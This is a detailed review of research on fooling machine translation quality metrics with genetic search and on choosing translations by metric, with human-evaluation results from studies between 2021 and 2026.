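This is positive as long as the candidate is shorter than the reference, so adding any word to a short translation raises its BLEU score until the lengths are about equal.

Jon and Bojar also tried to find a text unrelated to the source that COMET-QE would score highly. Some translation services use such metrics to decide whether a machine translation can go straight to the client or needs a human editor. The researchers had ChatGPT write 40 paraphrases of a message that recommends investing in a company called Adversarial LLC and asks for money to be sent to its bank account. The paraphrases replaced the 40 translations as the initial population, and the search could only use words from them.

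A version of the message scored higher than the machine translation for 13 of the 150 source sentences (9%), compared with 95% for the main search. In all ten published cases, the machine translation had scored below zero, whereas the translation model's ordinary output averaged 0.24. For "Je intimní" ("It is intimate"), the message scored 0.400 and the machine translation, "He's intimate", scored −0.069. But "It is intimate", a candidate from the main experiment, had scored 0.640 on the same metric, so QE reranking would have selected it over the message if both had been available. The same is true of the only other sentence that appears in both published lists.

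A service that accepts everything above a fixed score has more reason to worry. Two of the ten published messages scored above 0.24, higher than the average real translation. The search also used only a small vocabulary of investment terms, and a larger one might have turned up more high-scoring messages.

### Searching without a reference

Jon and Bojar also used their algorithm to search for better translations. In these runs it has no human reference, so it scores each text by MBR decoding, with the 40 initial candidates as stand-in references throughout. UniTE again serves as the check, now with access to the real reference.

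One of the two possible baselines is the translation model's most probable candidate. The other, which is harder to beat, is the candidate that MBR decoding picks from the initial 40 using the same metrics. The table shows the percentage of sentences on which the UniTE score rose, fell or stayed the same.

| Optimised metric | Against the most probable candidate: rose / fell / same | Against MBR decoding: rose / fell / same |
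|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 22 / 29 / 49 | 1 / 7 / 92 |
| chrF | 13 / 69 / 18 | 1 / 65 / 33 |
| COMET | 54 / 39 / 7 | 23 / 32 / 45 |
| COMET + COMET-QE + BLEU | 62 / 35 / 3 | 43 / 35 / 23 |

Genetic search with BLEU changed almost nothing compared with MBR decoding. When BLEU measures only similarity to the initial candidates, the candidate most similar to the others already has a high score, and few edits can raise it.

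Editing translations to raise only their COMET score was slightly counterproductive when MBR decoding had already selected the best available candidate. The held-out metric, UniTE, fell on 32% of the sentences and rose on 23%. A practical system would more likely work under these conditions than with a known reference.

Adding the scores of three metrics gave the best result. Relative to the most probable candidate, UniTE scores rose for 62% of the sentences and fell for 35%. Much of that gain again comes from choosing well among the 40 candidates, since relative to MBR decoding with the same three metrics, UniTE scores rose for only 43% and fell for 35%.

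When the search used only words from the candidates, adding BLEU to COMET and COMET-QE raised the mean UniTE score after the search from 0.344 to 0.395. Plain MBR decoding with all three metrics reached 0.369. BLEU is a poor objective by itself, but in this sum it probably helps by penalizing nonsense words that raise both COMET scores but match none of the stand-in references. Yan and colleagues had a similar result in training, where adding BERTScore to BLEURT stopped their model from producing hotel reviews.

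Whether the three-metric search improved on MBR decoding depends on the held-out metric. The UniTE score rose from 0.368 to 0.394 and the 2022 COMET score from 0.852 to 0.859, both statistically significant gains, but the BLEURT score fell from 0.725 to 0.717. Jon and Bojar tested such differences by resampling the 150 sentences many times, and plain MBR decoding had the higher BLEURT score in about 98% of the samples. Scores from Cometinho, a small, fast version of COMET, also tended to favour plain MBR decoding. Jon and Bojar put more trust in UniTE and the 2022 COMET model, which is reasonable given their better record. But that COMET model, unlike BLEURT, is closely related to the two COMET models in the sum that the search maximised.

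### Later results

*Are We Losing Textual Diversity to Natural Language Processing?* (2024), a thesis proposal that builds on this work, calls the count of disagreements a "rudimentary indicator" of a metric's robustness. It also reports that the group entered the genetic algorithm in the WMT 2023 translation competition and found newer versions of COMET more robust than the 2020 models, although combining several metrics still helped. The 38% and 95% figures, which are for two models from 2020, are therefore probably too high for their successors.

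The competition also provided some of the human evaluation that the first study lacked. The group used the algorithm to modify the output of two other systems, one translating from English into Czech and one from Czech into Ukrainian. Human evaluators scored the modified translations slightly higher in both cases, but not significantly so. This suggests that the search does not ruin translations when several metrics constrain it. The evaluation did not cover the single-metric runs, in which most of the damage occurred.

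Nobody appears to have repeated the original count on another language pair or with current metrics such as MetricX-25. The closest recent work, *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026), uses reinforcement learning and data from WMT 2025 to rewrite source texts, rather than translations, so that they become harder to translate. One of its rewriting models achieved the lowest score on Sentinel, an automatic measure of translation difficulty, but translations of its texts scored slightly higher on COMET than translations of the originals. Models whose reward was based on COMET lowered both COMET and Sentinel scores. As in the Czech experiment, how far a gain on one metric carried over to another depended heavily on which one was optimised.

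## Searching for disagreement directly and checking the results by hand (2024)

The 2023 genetic search raised one metric's score without controlling whether the translation got better or worse, and used UniTE's score afterwards to judge which had happened. In *GAATME*, Jon and Bojar (2024) searched for disagreement directly by rewarding candidates for scoring badly on other metrics. They also read a sample of the results themselves. Their rates therefore count serious translation errors, whereas the 2023 rates counted drops in a second metric's score.

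### Giving the other metrics a negative weight

The genetic algorithm works as before, but the fitness of a candidate y is now

F(y) = O(y) − w · [C₁(y) + C₂(y) + … + Cₖ(y)]

O is the optimised metric, and C₁ to Cₖ are other metrics, which Jon and Bojar call control metrics. They tried seven values of w: 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1. With w = 0 the search only maximises O, as in 2023. With a larger w, a candidate can gain fitness by scoring worse on the controls, provided it doesn't lose too much on O.

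The controls are chrF, BLEU, UniTE, COMET-22 and CometKiwi, except whichever of them the search is optimising. For COMET-22 and CometKiwi, the study uses the single public models, not the ensembles that competed at WMT 2022. BLEURT-20 and the 2020 COMET model are used only as metrics to optimise. BLEURT takes about five times as much computation as COMET, and the 2020 COMET model's scores had agreed poorly with human judgement on texts of this kind.

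F is a weighted sum, so the average scores from the COMET-22 runs are enough to show the trade-off. BLEU and chrF range from 0 to 1 in the formula.

| Translations | COMET-22 | chrF | BLEU | CometKiwi | UniTE | Sum of controls | F at w = 0 | F at w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model's own | 0.794 | 0.641 | 0.399 | 0.751 | 0.123 | 1.914 | 0.794 | 0.603 |
| After search with w = 0 | 0.879 | 0.694 | 0.484 | 0.742 | 0.311 | 2.231 | 0.879 | 0.656 |
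| After search with w = 0.1 | 0.788 | 0.355 | 0.023 | 0.449 | −1.194 | −0.367 | 0.788 | 0.825 |

At w = 0, the translations in the second row have the highest fitness. At w = 0.1, those in the third row have the highest fitness by a wide margin, although their COMET-22 average is the lowest. UniTE contributes more than half of the drop in the sum of controls, because its scores can fall much further below zero than those of the other three metrics.

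The source sentences now come from the WMT 2022 Czech–English test set instead of the 2018 one, and the search runs for 150 generations instead of 300. The translation model is the same. Replacement words come from the full English wordlist and, for the first time, from the human reference, so the search always has some correct words available along with many irrelevant ones.

### Reading fifty translations per setting

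Once a metric is part of the fitness function, its low score is no longer independent evidence that a text is bad. Jon and Bojar therefore read 50 translations for each optimised metric at w = 0 and another 50 at w = 0.1, all from the same source sentences. They looked for omissions, misinterpretations, additions unrelated to the source, needless repetitions and severe word-order errors. They counted a translation as adversarial if the search had introduced one of these errors while raising the optimised metric's score.

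The table gives the percentage of adversarial translations. The 95% confidence intervals in brackets are calculated from the sample size by Wilson's method and are not from the paper. The last column gives the percentage with a new serious error at w = 0.1, whether or not the score rose.

| Optimised metric | Adversarial, w = 0 | Adversarial, w = 0.1 | New serious error, w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
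| chrF | 78 (65–87) | 96 (87–99) | 100 |
| BLEURT | 78 (65–87) | 76 (63–86) | 100 |
| BLEU | 70 (56–81) | 98 (90–100) | 100 |
| COMET-22 | 26 (16–40) | 38 (26–52) | 100 |
| COMET 2020 | 22 (13–35) | 78 (65–87) | 96 |
| UniTE | 22 (13–35) | 44 (31–58) | 44 |
| CometKiwi | 20 (11–33) | 30 (19–44) | 100 |

Without a penalty, the metrics fall into two groups. Raising the chrF, BLEURT or BLEU score introduced a serious error in at least 70% of the sample, while raising any of the other four did so in about a quarter or less. Fifty sentences are enough to establish the gap between the groups but not the order within them. For example, COMET-22 had errors in 13 sentences (26%) and CometKiwi in 10 (20%). The intervals also leave out any uncertainty in the judgements, which Jon and Bojar made themselves without reporting a measure of agreement between readers.

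Given these rates, average scores seem rather unreliable as a warning of serious errors. When the search optimised COMET-22 without a penalty, the averages of five of the six other metrics rose, including BLEU from 39.9 to 48.4 and UniTE from 0.123 to 0.311, but about a quarter of the translations had a new serious error. BLEU and chrF both rose by about one point when the search optimised BLEURT, although 78% of the translations gained a serious error. UniTE and COMET-22 fell in that run, so whether a held-out average gave any warning depended on which metric was held out.

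An average can also suggest a weakness that isn't there. Jon and Bojar describe CometKiwi as very susceptible because most other metrics fell when they optimised for it, even without a penalty. But most of these falls were small (UniTE went from 0.123 to 0.080), COMET-22 and BLEURT rose slightly, and the manual check found fewer serious errors for CometKiwi than for any other metric. CometKiwi doesn't use the reference, so optimising for it does nothing to preserve the reference's wording. That alone could account for BLEU's fall from 39.9 to 35.3.

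### Why every translation had an error but only 38% counted

With COMET-22 as the optimised metric and w = 0.1, all 50 translations contained a new serious error, but only 19 scored higher than before the search, because F does not require O to rise. The search can increase F by damaging a translation so badly that the control scores drop sharply, as long as COMET-22 falls only a little. Compared with the translation model's own output, the penalised search lost 0.006 in COMET-22 score on average and gained 0.228 from the lower control scores.

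So the 38% depends on the choice of w as well as on COMET-22. Jon and Bojar call their settings arbitrary, and the averages at smaller weights suggest that a weight of 0.1 was too large for this metric. BLEURT is the held-out check in the table because it was not among the controls.

| w | COMET-22 when optimised | BLEURT in the same run | CometKiwi when optimised | BLEURT in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
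| Before the search | 0.794 | 0.671 | 0.751 | 0.671 |
| 0 | 0.879 | 0.710 | 0.824 | 0.674 |
| 0.01 | 0.876 | 0.681 | 0.819 | 0.629 |
| 0.02 | 0.867 | 0.621 | 0.810 | 0.551 |
| 0.03 | 0.854 | 0.569 | 0.801 | 0.510 |
| 0.05 | 0.828 | 0.490 | 0.783 | 0.449 |
| 0.1 | 0.788 | 0.401 | 0.752 | 0.402 |

At w = 0.05, both optimised metrics still averaged well above their starting scores, while BLEU had dropped to 12.3 in the COMET-22 run and 6.9 in the CometKiwi run. Most translations with so little in common with the reference probably contain serious errors, though BLEU alone can't prove it. If they do, the share of adversarial translations was well above the 38% and 30% found at w = 0.1. Nobody read the translations produced at 0.05, so 38% and 30% are better understood as minimum estimates of how often this kind of search can produce adversarial translations.

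UniTE shows a different pattern, with 44% in both columns. Its score rose for every sampled translation, and 56% of them had no new serious error. Some of this is probably robustness, but the penalty was also weaker in the UniTE runs than in the others. A metric can't be its own control, so the UniTE runs left out UniTE's own score, which was the control that fell furthest in the COMET-22 runs. The sum of controls in the UniTE runs fell only from 2.681 to 2.436 between w = 0 and w = 0.1.

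The scales cause a similar problem for the two COMET models. An unpenalised search raised the 2020 model's average by 0.369 and COMET-22's by only 0.085. The same penalty can therefore cancel the whole gain on COMET-22 while leaving most of the gain on the 2020 model. This may partly explain why the 2020 model reached 78% at w = 0.1 and COMET-22 only 38%. A fairer comparison would have rescaled the metrics first, or required O to stay above its starting value.

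Jon and Bojar conclude that COMET-22 and UniTE are particularly robust, while BLEURT, BLEU and chrF are easy to deceive. The claim about BLEURT, BLEU and chrF is well supported, since it holds without any penalty and the gaps are large. The data also show that COMET-22 and UniTE are more robust than those three metrics, but not that either is more robust than CometKiwi.

Yan and colleagues found a similar ranking when they trained translation models, with BLEURT failing badly and COMET and UniTE proving more robust. Because the two methods are so different, their agreement makes it less likely that BLEURT's poor result is an artifact of the genetic search.

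### A string of rare words that BLEURT scores at 0.82

One of the published BLEURT examples starts from a sentence about hunting. The translation model produced "By the time I got off my seat, it was gone." The human reference is "By the time I got off the deer-stand, he was gone." The search turned the translation into this:

"Idun epicanthi got achenium tundun terebinthial off Ladakhi Morgenthaler gone.. ecliptically scholium mesonasal"

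Idun is a Norse goddess, an achenium is a dry fruit with one seed, and a scholium is a note in a margin. BLEURT scored the original translation 0.3965 and this string 0.8183.

Some of that rise comes from the low starting point. The original translation turns a hunter's stand into a seat and "he" into "it", but it keeps the rest of the sentence, so 0.40 looks too low. Huang and Baldwin had found that learned metrics often penalize flawed text too heavily. But the translation model's real output averaged 0.671 on BLEURT over the test set, and the string scored about 0.15 higher than that. A service that accepted any translation above a fixed BLEURT score would probably have accepted the string.

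The string keeps "got", "off" and "gone" from the reference, in that order, but shared words don't seem to be necessary. In the second published example, about a hockey goalkeeper's absence, only "NHL" and "months" remain, alongside words such as "succinimid" and "cheongsam", and the score rises from 0.57 to 0.85.

Jon and Bojar observe that BLEURT seems to favour unfamiliar words and words from other languages. They discovered only after the experiments that their English wordlist contained such words by mistake. *Are We Losing Textual Diversity to Natural Language Processing?* describes an overwhelming preference for words that don't exist in the target language. Although BLEURT-20's training data included random tokens, the network evidently did not learn to reject every jumble of words. Nobody has tested what distinguishes the jumbles that score highly.

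Oddly, BLEURT also averaged higher after the search with a penalty of w = 0.1 (0.833) than after the search without one (0.822). A penalty can't raise the highest BLEURT score that exists for a sentence, so the unpenalised search must have missed it for some sentences. This is probably because the starting translations were mostly correct and small changes to them led to other fairly sensible texts, while the penalty drove the search away from these and into nonsense that BLEURT scores even higher. Still, 24% of the sample ended with a lower BLEURT score than before.

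These texts are all in English, and Yan and colleagues could not make BLEURT collapse when training models to translate into English. Their models stayed near ordinary English and would almost never have produced a word like "terebinthial", whereas the genetic search draws such words from a list. BLEURT therefore did have a weakness in English, but training had not exposed it. It is unknown whether any of these strings would score highly against every reference, as the German hotel review seemed to.

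The texts that raised COMET-22's score look quite different. In a sentence about the British royal family, the search introduced "Prince Pippo, Duke of Goldwyn" and changed Prince George to Alexander. It also fixed the original translation's clumsy grammar, and the score rose from 0.77 to 0.84. The 2020 COMET model also penalized wrong names only slightly, so the newer version has the same weakness. CometKiwi's score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 when a save rate of 92.3% became a "touchdown rate at 92.3 Basilica".

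### From 95% for COMET-QE to 20% for CometKiwi

In 2023, raising the COMET-QE score lowered the UniTE score on 95% of sentences. In 2024, raising the CometKiwi score without a penalty produced adversarial translations in 20% of the sample. Both are COMET models that take only the source and the translation as input, but the two figures differ in nearly every other way.

The standard for calling a translation bad was much stricter in 2024, when a reader had to find a serious error, than in 2023, when a tiny fall in its UniTE score was enough. The test set, the number of generations and the available words also changed. The starting point may differ too, because the published 2024 test sets list the translation model's first candidate as the text to beat, while the 2023 count used the candidate that already scored highest on the optimised metric.

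Two metrics went through both studies unchanged, which gives a rough idea of how much these differences matter:

| Optimised metric | Held-out disagreement, 2023 (%) | New serious error and higher score, 2024, w = 0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 75 | 70 |
| COMET 2020 | 38 | 22 |
| COMET-QE (2023), CometKiwi (2024) | 95 | 20 |

BLEU's rate fell by 5 points and the 2020 COMET model's fell by 16. If the change of standard and settings had a similar effect on the reference-free models, most of the 75-point drop must come from replacing COMET-QE with CometKiwi. The UniTE averages support this. They fell from about 0.3 to −0.326 when Jon and Bojar optimised COMET-QE with the full wordlist, but only from 0.123 to 0.080 when they optimised CometKiwi.

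Jon, Popel and Bojar (2023) made a more direct comparison in *CUNI at WMT23 General Translation Task*. They ran the genetic search twice on the same 150 sentences from WMT 2018, first using the sum of the 2020 COMET and COMET-QE scores as fitness, then the sum of the scores from their two 2022 successors. These runs had no human reference, so COMET scored translations against the initial candidates.

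| | BLEU | BLEURT | UniTE | Newly created texts in the output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 30.1 | 0.707 | 0.301 | 0 |
| 2020 COMET and COMET-QE | 25.1 | 0.705 | 0.372 | 86 |
| 2022 COMET and CometKiwi | 31.7 | 0.731 | 0.406 | 57 |

All three held-out metrics rose with the 2022 pair, but with the 2020 pair BLEU fell five points and BLEURT didn't improve. Jon and colleagues suggest that developers designed the newer versions to cope better with hallucinations and unexpected words, which a genetic search is bound to introduce. In runs with COMET as the only metric, the 2020 and 2022 versions gave nearly the same results on these sentences, with BLEU at 29.7 and 29.8 and UniTE at 0.336 and 0.344. This suggests most of the gap between the pairs comes from the reference-free models, although the paper includes no run with CometKiwi alone.

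The difference may come from the models' designs. Unbabel's *wmt20-comet-qe-da*, the documentation page for COMET-QE, calls the model's score "unbounded and noisy" and recommends using the model only for ranking. Unbabel's *wmt22-cometkiwi-da* gives CometKiwi's score range as 0 to 1 and lists InfoXLM as the underlying language model, where COMET-QE used XLM-RoBERTa. According to Rei and colleagues, the CometKiwi models were first trained on 657,000 rated translations together with their references, and some also learned to label each word of a translation as correct or wrong. This word-level training could plausibly help against a search that inserts wrong words. No one has tested which of these changes made the difference.

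CometKiwi's 20% figure also applies only to a search that does not target disagreement. With w = 0.05, CometKiwi gave texts with an average BLEU of 6.9 higher scores than at the start.

### What the rates leave open

Penalised runs tend to miss flaws that all the metrics share. If every metric overrates the same bad text, that text has high control scores, so the negative weights steer the search away from it and towards flaws peculiar to one metric. Only the reading of the unpenalised translations could reveal shared flaws, and it covered 50 sentences per metric.

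The rates also do not measure how often an ordinary translation system produces text of this kind. For each sentence, the search could score up to 300,000 candidates, had access to the human reference, and drew words from a list that no translation model would use. A system that picks the best of 100 samples has far fewer chances to find an overrated text. The study covers only one translation model and one language direction.

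Nobody seems to have published the same search for xCOMET or MetricX. Tests without a search suggest that these newer metrics are better but still have weaknesses. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) left the translation unchanged, damaged the reference in seven ways, and counted how often the score rose. On average, it rose in 12% of cases for UniTE, 8% for xCOMET and 7% for MetricX-24. When they replaced names in the reference, the rates were 65%, 27% and 23%. These name figures need some caution because the same replacements raised chrF by an average of 43 points, which a few wrong names would hardly explain. *Remedy-R* (2025) reports cruder failures. On a scale from 0 to 100, xCOMET gave empty translations 74 and copies of the source 82, even though its training data included artificial examples of empty or hallucinated translations.

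## Choosing the best-scoring candidate: human raters against held-out metrics (2022 to 2025)

MBR decoding and QE reranking usually choose from a few dozen to a thousand of the translation model's own samples. The chosen translations are rarely nonsense, so human raters are needed to establish whether choosing by metric improves the output. The first large studies found that it often did.

### Gains with BLEURT and COMET in 2021 and 2022

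Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence from 375-million-parameter models, one for English to German and one for German to English. They ran MBR decoding separately with lexical metrics, two versions of BLEURT, and YiSi, which compares word vectors much as BERTScore does. Professional translators then rated the chosen translations using MQM. The table gives the English–German results, with BLEURT multiplied by 100.

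| Translation | BLEU | BLEURT v0.2 | MQM error points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, no metric | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.030 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.855 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 71.4 | 2.139 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | 71.6 | 2.445 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.1 | 29.2 | 77.1 | 1.571 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.661 |
| Human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.388 |

Both versions of BLEURT reduced the error points by about a fifth, and both differences were statistically significant. BLEU fell by five to nine points in the same runs, so a developer relying on BLEU would have rejected the improvement. From German into English, beam search already had only 0.345 error points, and the reduction to 0.272 with BLEURT v0.2 was not significant.

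Even in this successful case, BLEURT overstated the gain. It scored the translations it selected above the human translation, which had less than a quarter as many error points.

The gain also depended on the candidates. When the group drew samples from a smaller model with 93 million parameters, MBR decoding raised BLEURT from 69.7 to 70.5, but the professionals' average rating, on a scale from 0 to 6, fell from 4.31 to 3.55. QE reranking did badly even with the larger model's samples. Beam search translations averaged 4.47, while those selected by two versions of COMET-QE averaged 4.05 and 3.44, and some of the selected translations were unrelated to the source. Freitag and colleagues suggest that QE reranking did badly because it does not compare the samples with each other. BLEURT, a held-out metric in both reranking runs, fell along with the ratings.

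A few months later, *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways of selecting translations by metric, using two large translation models for news and two small ones for talks. The methods included QE reranking with COMET-QE alone and MBR decoding with the 2020 COMET model. Another method, "tuned reranking", ranked candidates by a weighted sum of four QE metrics and the translation model's log-probability, with the weights chosen to maximise COMET on a separate set of sentences. The last method used tuned reranking to shortlist candidates for MBR decoding. People rated the results from 1 to 5, and an asterisk marks a significant improvement over beam search.

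| Test set | Beam search | COMET-QE reranking | Tuned reranking | MBR with COMET | Shortlist, then MBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German news | 4.28 | 4.19 | 4.33 | 4.27 | 4.30 |
| English–Russian news | 3.62 | 3.25 | 3.65 | 3.66 | 3.72* |
| English–German talks | 3.68 | 3.67 | 3.90* | 3.79* | 3.83* |
| English–French talks | 3.92 | 3.63 | 4.05* | 4.05* | 4.09* |

The last three methods beat beam search in 11 of 12 cases, seven of them significantly. Six of the seven significant wins came from the small models, which had more room for improvement. MBR decoding hurt the small model in the 2021 study but not these, perhaps because their candidates came from beam search instead of unrestricted sampling.

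COMET-QE reranking lowered the human rating on all four test sets, though only slightly on two of them. COMET rose on all four, and Fernandes and colleagues warned of "metric overfitting" when the optimised metric and the evaluation metric are the same or similar. Their figures suggest the problem is wider, because BLEURT also rose on all four sets, although Google built it on a different pretrained network. BLEU and chrF fell, in line with the human ratings, but they were no more reliable in general. Both also fell for English–German news under tuned reranking, which people rated slightly above beam search.

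### Selecting from a large language model's samples (2024)

In November 2024, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag published a much larger test with Google's large language model Gemini 1.0 Pro. They sampled 128 translations of each source sentence and used each metric to select one, by MBR decoding if the metric needs a reference and by QE reranking if it does not. They then scored each metric's selections with all the metrics.

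Metrics tended to give the highest scores to translations selected by related metrics. The largest xCOMET model gave higher scores to those selected by CometKiwi and a smaller xCOMET model, and MetricX to those selected by its reference-free version, MetricX-QE. The related metrics could all have been good at identifying the same good translations, so the group turned to human raters.

The raters used MQM to annotate 400 segments in each of six language pairs. The same person rated every version of a segment, so differences in strictness between raters could not affect the comparison. The table gives the average error points, and an asterisk marks a significant difference from greedy decoding in either direction. AfriCOMET and IndicCOMET are versions of COMET for African and Indian languages, and the last row is a combination of metrics, explained below.

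| Selected by | English–German | Chinese–English | English–Swahili | English–Hausa | English–Hindi | English–Malayalam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (greedy) | 2.22 | 2.56 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 1.74 |
| MetricX | 2.38 | 3.15* | 1.08 | 1.07 | 0.70 | 1.70 |
| MetricX-QE | 2.32 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 2.60* |
| xCOMET-XXL | 2.74 | 3.04* | – | – | – | – |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 2.96* | 2.98 | – | – | – | – |
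| COMET-22 | 2.07 | 2.65 | – | – | – | – |
| AfriCOMET | – | – | 0.97 | 1.17 | – | – |
| AfriCOMET-QE | – | – | 1.44* | 1.29 | – | – |
| IndicCOMET | – | – | – | – | 0.93 | 2.29* |
| Average rank | 1.89 | 2.49 | 0.75* | 0.85 | 0.78 | 1.31* |

Selection by a single metric gave more error points than greedy decoding in 18 of 24 comparisons, and six of those 18 differences were significant. Selection gave fewer error points in the other six comparisons, but none of those differences was significant. If selection had no effect, 24 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about one significant difference on average, counting both directions. Together, the results are fairly strong evidence that selection by a single metric does harm, though most of the individual differences could be due to chance.

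Held-out metrics did not reveal this harm. Across all six language pairs, the translations selected by MetricX-QE averaged 1.77 error points, significantly more than greedy decoding's 1.52. Yet MetricX, two sizes of xCOMET and three versions of CometKiwi all scored them above the greedy translations. Five of these six metrics come from Unbabel rather than Google, which developed MetricX-QE, so testing with another developer's metric would have led to the same wrong conclusion.

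### A false statement about stock

In one example, from a Chinese customer review, the customer had phoned to ask whether an order had shipped. The next sentence says the seller replied that it hadn't but could ship in the afternoon. MBR decoding with MetricX and with xCOMET-XXL both selected a translation in which the seller says "they don't have it in stock yet". The source mentions no stock shortage, and the rater gave this translation 10 points for accuracy.

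The table compares it with three other candidates. The MetricX, xCOMET and COMET-22 scores use a human reference, which MBR decoding did not have. Lower is better for the error points and both MetricX columns.

| Candidate | Error points | MetricX | MetricX-QE | xCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi-XXL | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "said not yet" (greedy) | 1 | 0.659 | 0.88 | 0.999 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
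| B: not in stock | 11 | 0.259 | 0.94 | 1.000 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| C: "hadn't shipped it" | 0 | 0.438 | 0.49 | 0.997 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| D: "not ready yet" | 0 | 0.264 | 0.67 | 0.998 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

A developer who selected with MetricX and checked the result with xCOMET would have concluded that B was better than A. Checking with CometKiwi or COMET-22 would have cast doubt on that conclusion. MetricX and MetricX-QE disagree here, as do xCOMET and CometKiwi, so the results don't divide by which team built the metric.

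B beats A by only 0.001 on xCOMET's scale from 0 to 1, and D by only 0.005 on MetricX's scale from 0 to 25. All four candidates are fluent and close to the reference in subject, so the metrics give them nearly perfect scores, and very small scoring errors decide which one wins. Amrhein and Sennrich found the same mechanism in translations with wrong numbers and names.

Human ratings are also noisy. The rater accepted "not ready yet" in D without a deduction but marked almost the same wording in another candidate as a major accuracy error. One such inconsistency has little effect on an average over 400 segments, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single example.

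### Why a held-out learned metric is not an independent judge

A held-out metric can share the optimised metric's errors. Both may have been trained on the same WMT ratings and built on similar pretrained language models, as Yan and colleagues suspected of COMET and UniTE. Researchers quoted in *Unbabel Tackles Metric Bias in AI Translation*, an article in the trade publication Slator, therefore call switching to another metric "insufficient". They add that a metric whose scores correlate spuriously with the optimised metric's may be just as misleading.

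A simple model shows how much correlation it takes. Suppose each metric's score is a translation's true quality q plus an error:

m₁ = q + e₁ for the optimised metric, and m₂ = q + e₂ for the held-out metric

If the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and equal spread, have correlation ρ and do not depend on q, then among the translations selected by m₁

average of e₂ = ρ · (average of e₁)

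The held-out metric's overestimate is thus a fraction ρ of the optimised metric's. In an invented example on a common scale, both metrics score the greedy translations correctly, and the selected translations are 0.10 worse. The optimised metric overrates the selected translations by 0.40, so its score rises by 0.30. With ρ = 0.5, the held-out metric overrates them by 0.20, so its score rises by 0.10 even though quality has fallen by 0.10. With ρ = 0.2, it overrates them by 0.08, so its score falls by 0.02, which is the right direction but less than the true fall.

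Held-out metrics could detect the worst failures of 2021 because those drops in quality were large enough to outweigh the error the metrics share. That error can mask smaller losses like those of 2024. A fall in a held-out learned metric is therefore more informative than a rise.

The metrics still agreed somewhat with the human raters on the translations selected in 2024. Kovacs and colleagues compared metric scores with the raters' MQM scores using Kendall correlation, which measures how consistently two sets of scores order pairs of items. With a human reference, MetricX reached 0.252 for Chinese–English but only 0.065 for English–German, while BLEURT reached 0.279 and 0.128. These figures cover only the translations that the raters saw, most of which a metric had selected for their high scores, so they are weak evidence of how the metrics perform on ordinary output. Kovacs and colleagues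 recommend human evaluation, where feasible, for any system that selects by metric.

### Why the gains of 2021 and 2022 did not return

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the translation models had improved. Gemini's greedy translations received fewer error points than the human references in five of the six language pairs, so selection had less to correct. They think the earlier gains may have come mostly from better fluency and style, which a large language model now provides without help from a metric, and that the loss of accuracy therefore outweighs the remaining benefit. The table shows the average error points by category over all six pairs. "Other" covers style, terminology and local conventions such as date formats.

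| Selected by | Accuracy | Fluency | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (greedy) | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 1.52 |
| MetricX | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.59 |
| MetricX-QE | 1.06 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 1.77 |
| MetricX-QE shortlist, then MetricX | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 1.53 |
| Average rank | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 1.27 |

MetricX improved style and terminology, but these gains were smaller than the loss in accuracy. The trade-off was clearest for Chinese–English, where fluency errors fell from 0.42 to 0.28 points and accuracy errors rose from 1.72 to 2.57.

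The earlier data support only part of this account. In the 2021 English–German study, BLEURT's selections had fewer major mistranslations than beam search (58 instead of 70) and fewer major omissions (7 instead of 18), so the gains included accuracy. But the largest reduction, from 151 to 98, was in terms that did not suit the context, and a modern language model may well choose such terms better from the start. The insignificant gain from German into English in 2021 also fits the idea that a good baseline leaves less room for improvement.

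Kovacs and colleagues also point out that MetricX does not use the source in MBR decoding. If many samples contain the same invented detail, a candidate with that detail will resemble most of them and be selected. This could explain some of the candidates MetricX selected, but not those selected by MetricX-QE, which uses the source and lowered accuracy even more.

The group had expected unfamiliar kinds of text, such as social media posts and transcribed speech, to be part of the problem, but the results showed no clear pattern by type of text. Another possible reason for the change is that the human evaluation did not include BLEURT, the metric behind the 2021 gains. Kovacs and colleagues used correlations with MQM scores to estimate how BLEURT would have done, which they call an imperfect simulation, and did not expect it or any other untested metric to do significantly better. A direct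 test would apply the same metrics to samples from an old and a new translation model and have the same people rate both.

### Averaging the ranks of several metrics

Combining metrics did produce a gain that human raters confirmed. Each metric k ranks the 128 samples from 0 (best) to 127 (worst), and the program selects the candidate with the lowest average rank:

ŷ = argmin over y in C of (1/K) · Σ rₖ(y), summed over the K metrics

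Using ranks avoids the unequal scales that affected Jon and Bojar's penalty. The four candidates from the shipping example show the effect when ranked by the published scores above, with tied candidates sharing a rank.

| Candidate | MetricX | MetricX-QE | xCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi-XXL | COMET-22 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "said not yet" | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| B: not in stock | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
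| C: "hadn't shipped it" | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| D: "not ready yet" | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

Two metrics rank the false statement first, but the other three rank it last or tied for last. Only CometKiwi ranks D first, but D wins because no metric ranks it worse than third.

The best combination tested in the human evaluation averaged the ranks from all metrics whose licences permit commercial use, which excludes xCOMET and CometKiwi. It had 1.27 error points, 16% fewer than greedy decoding, a highly significant difference. It did better than greedy decoding in all six language pairs, but the difference was significant in only two. In the breakdown by error type, the combination kept the gain in style and terminology without the loss in accuracy.

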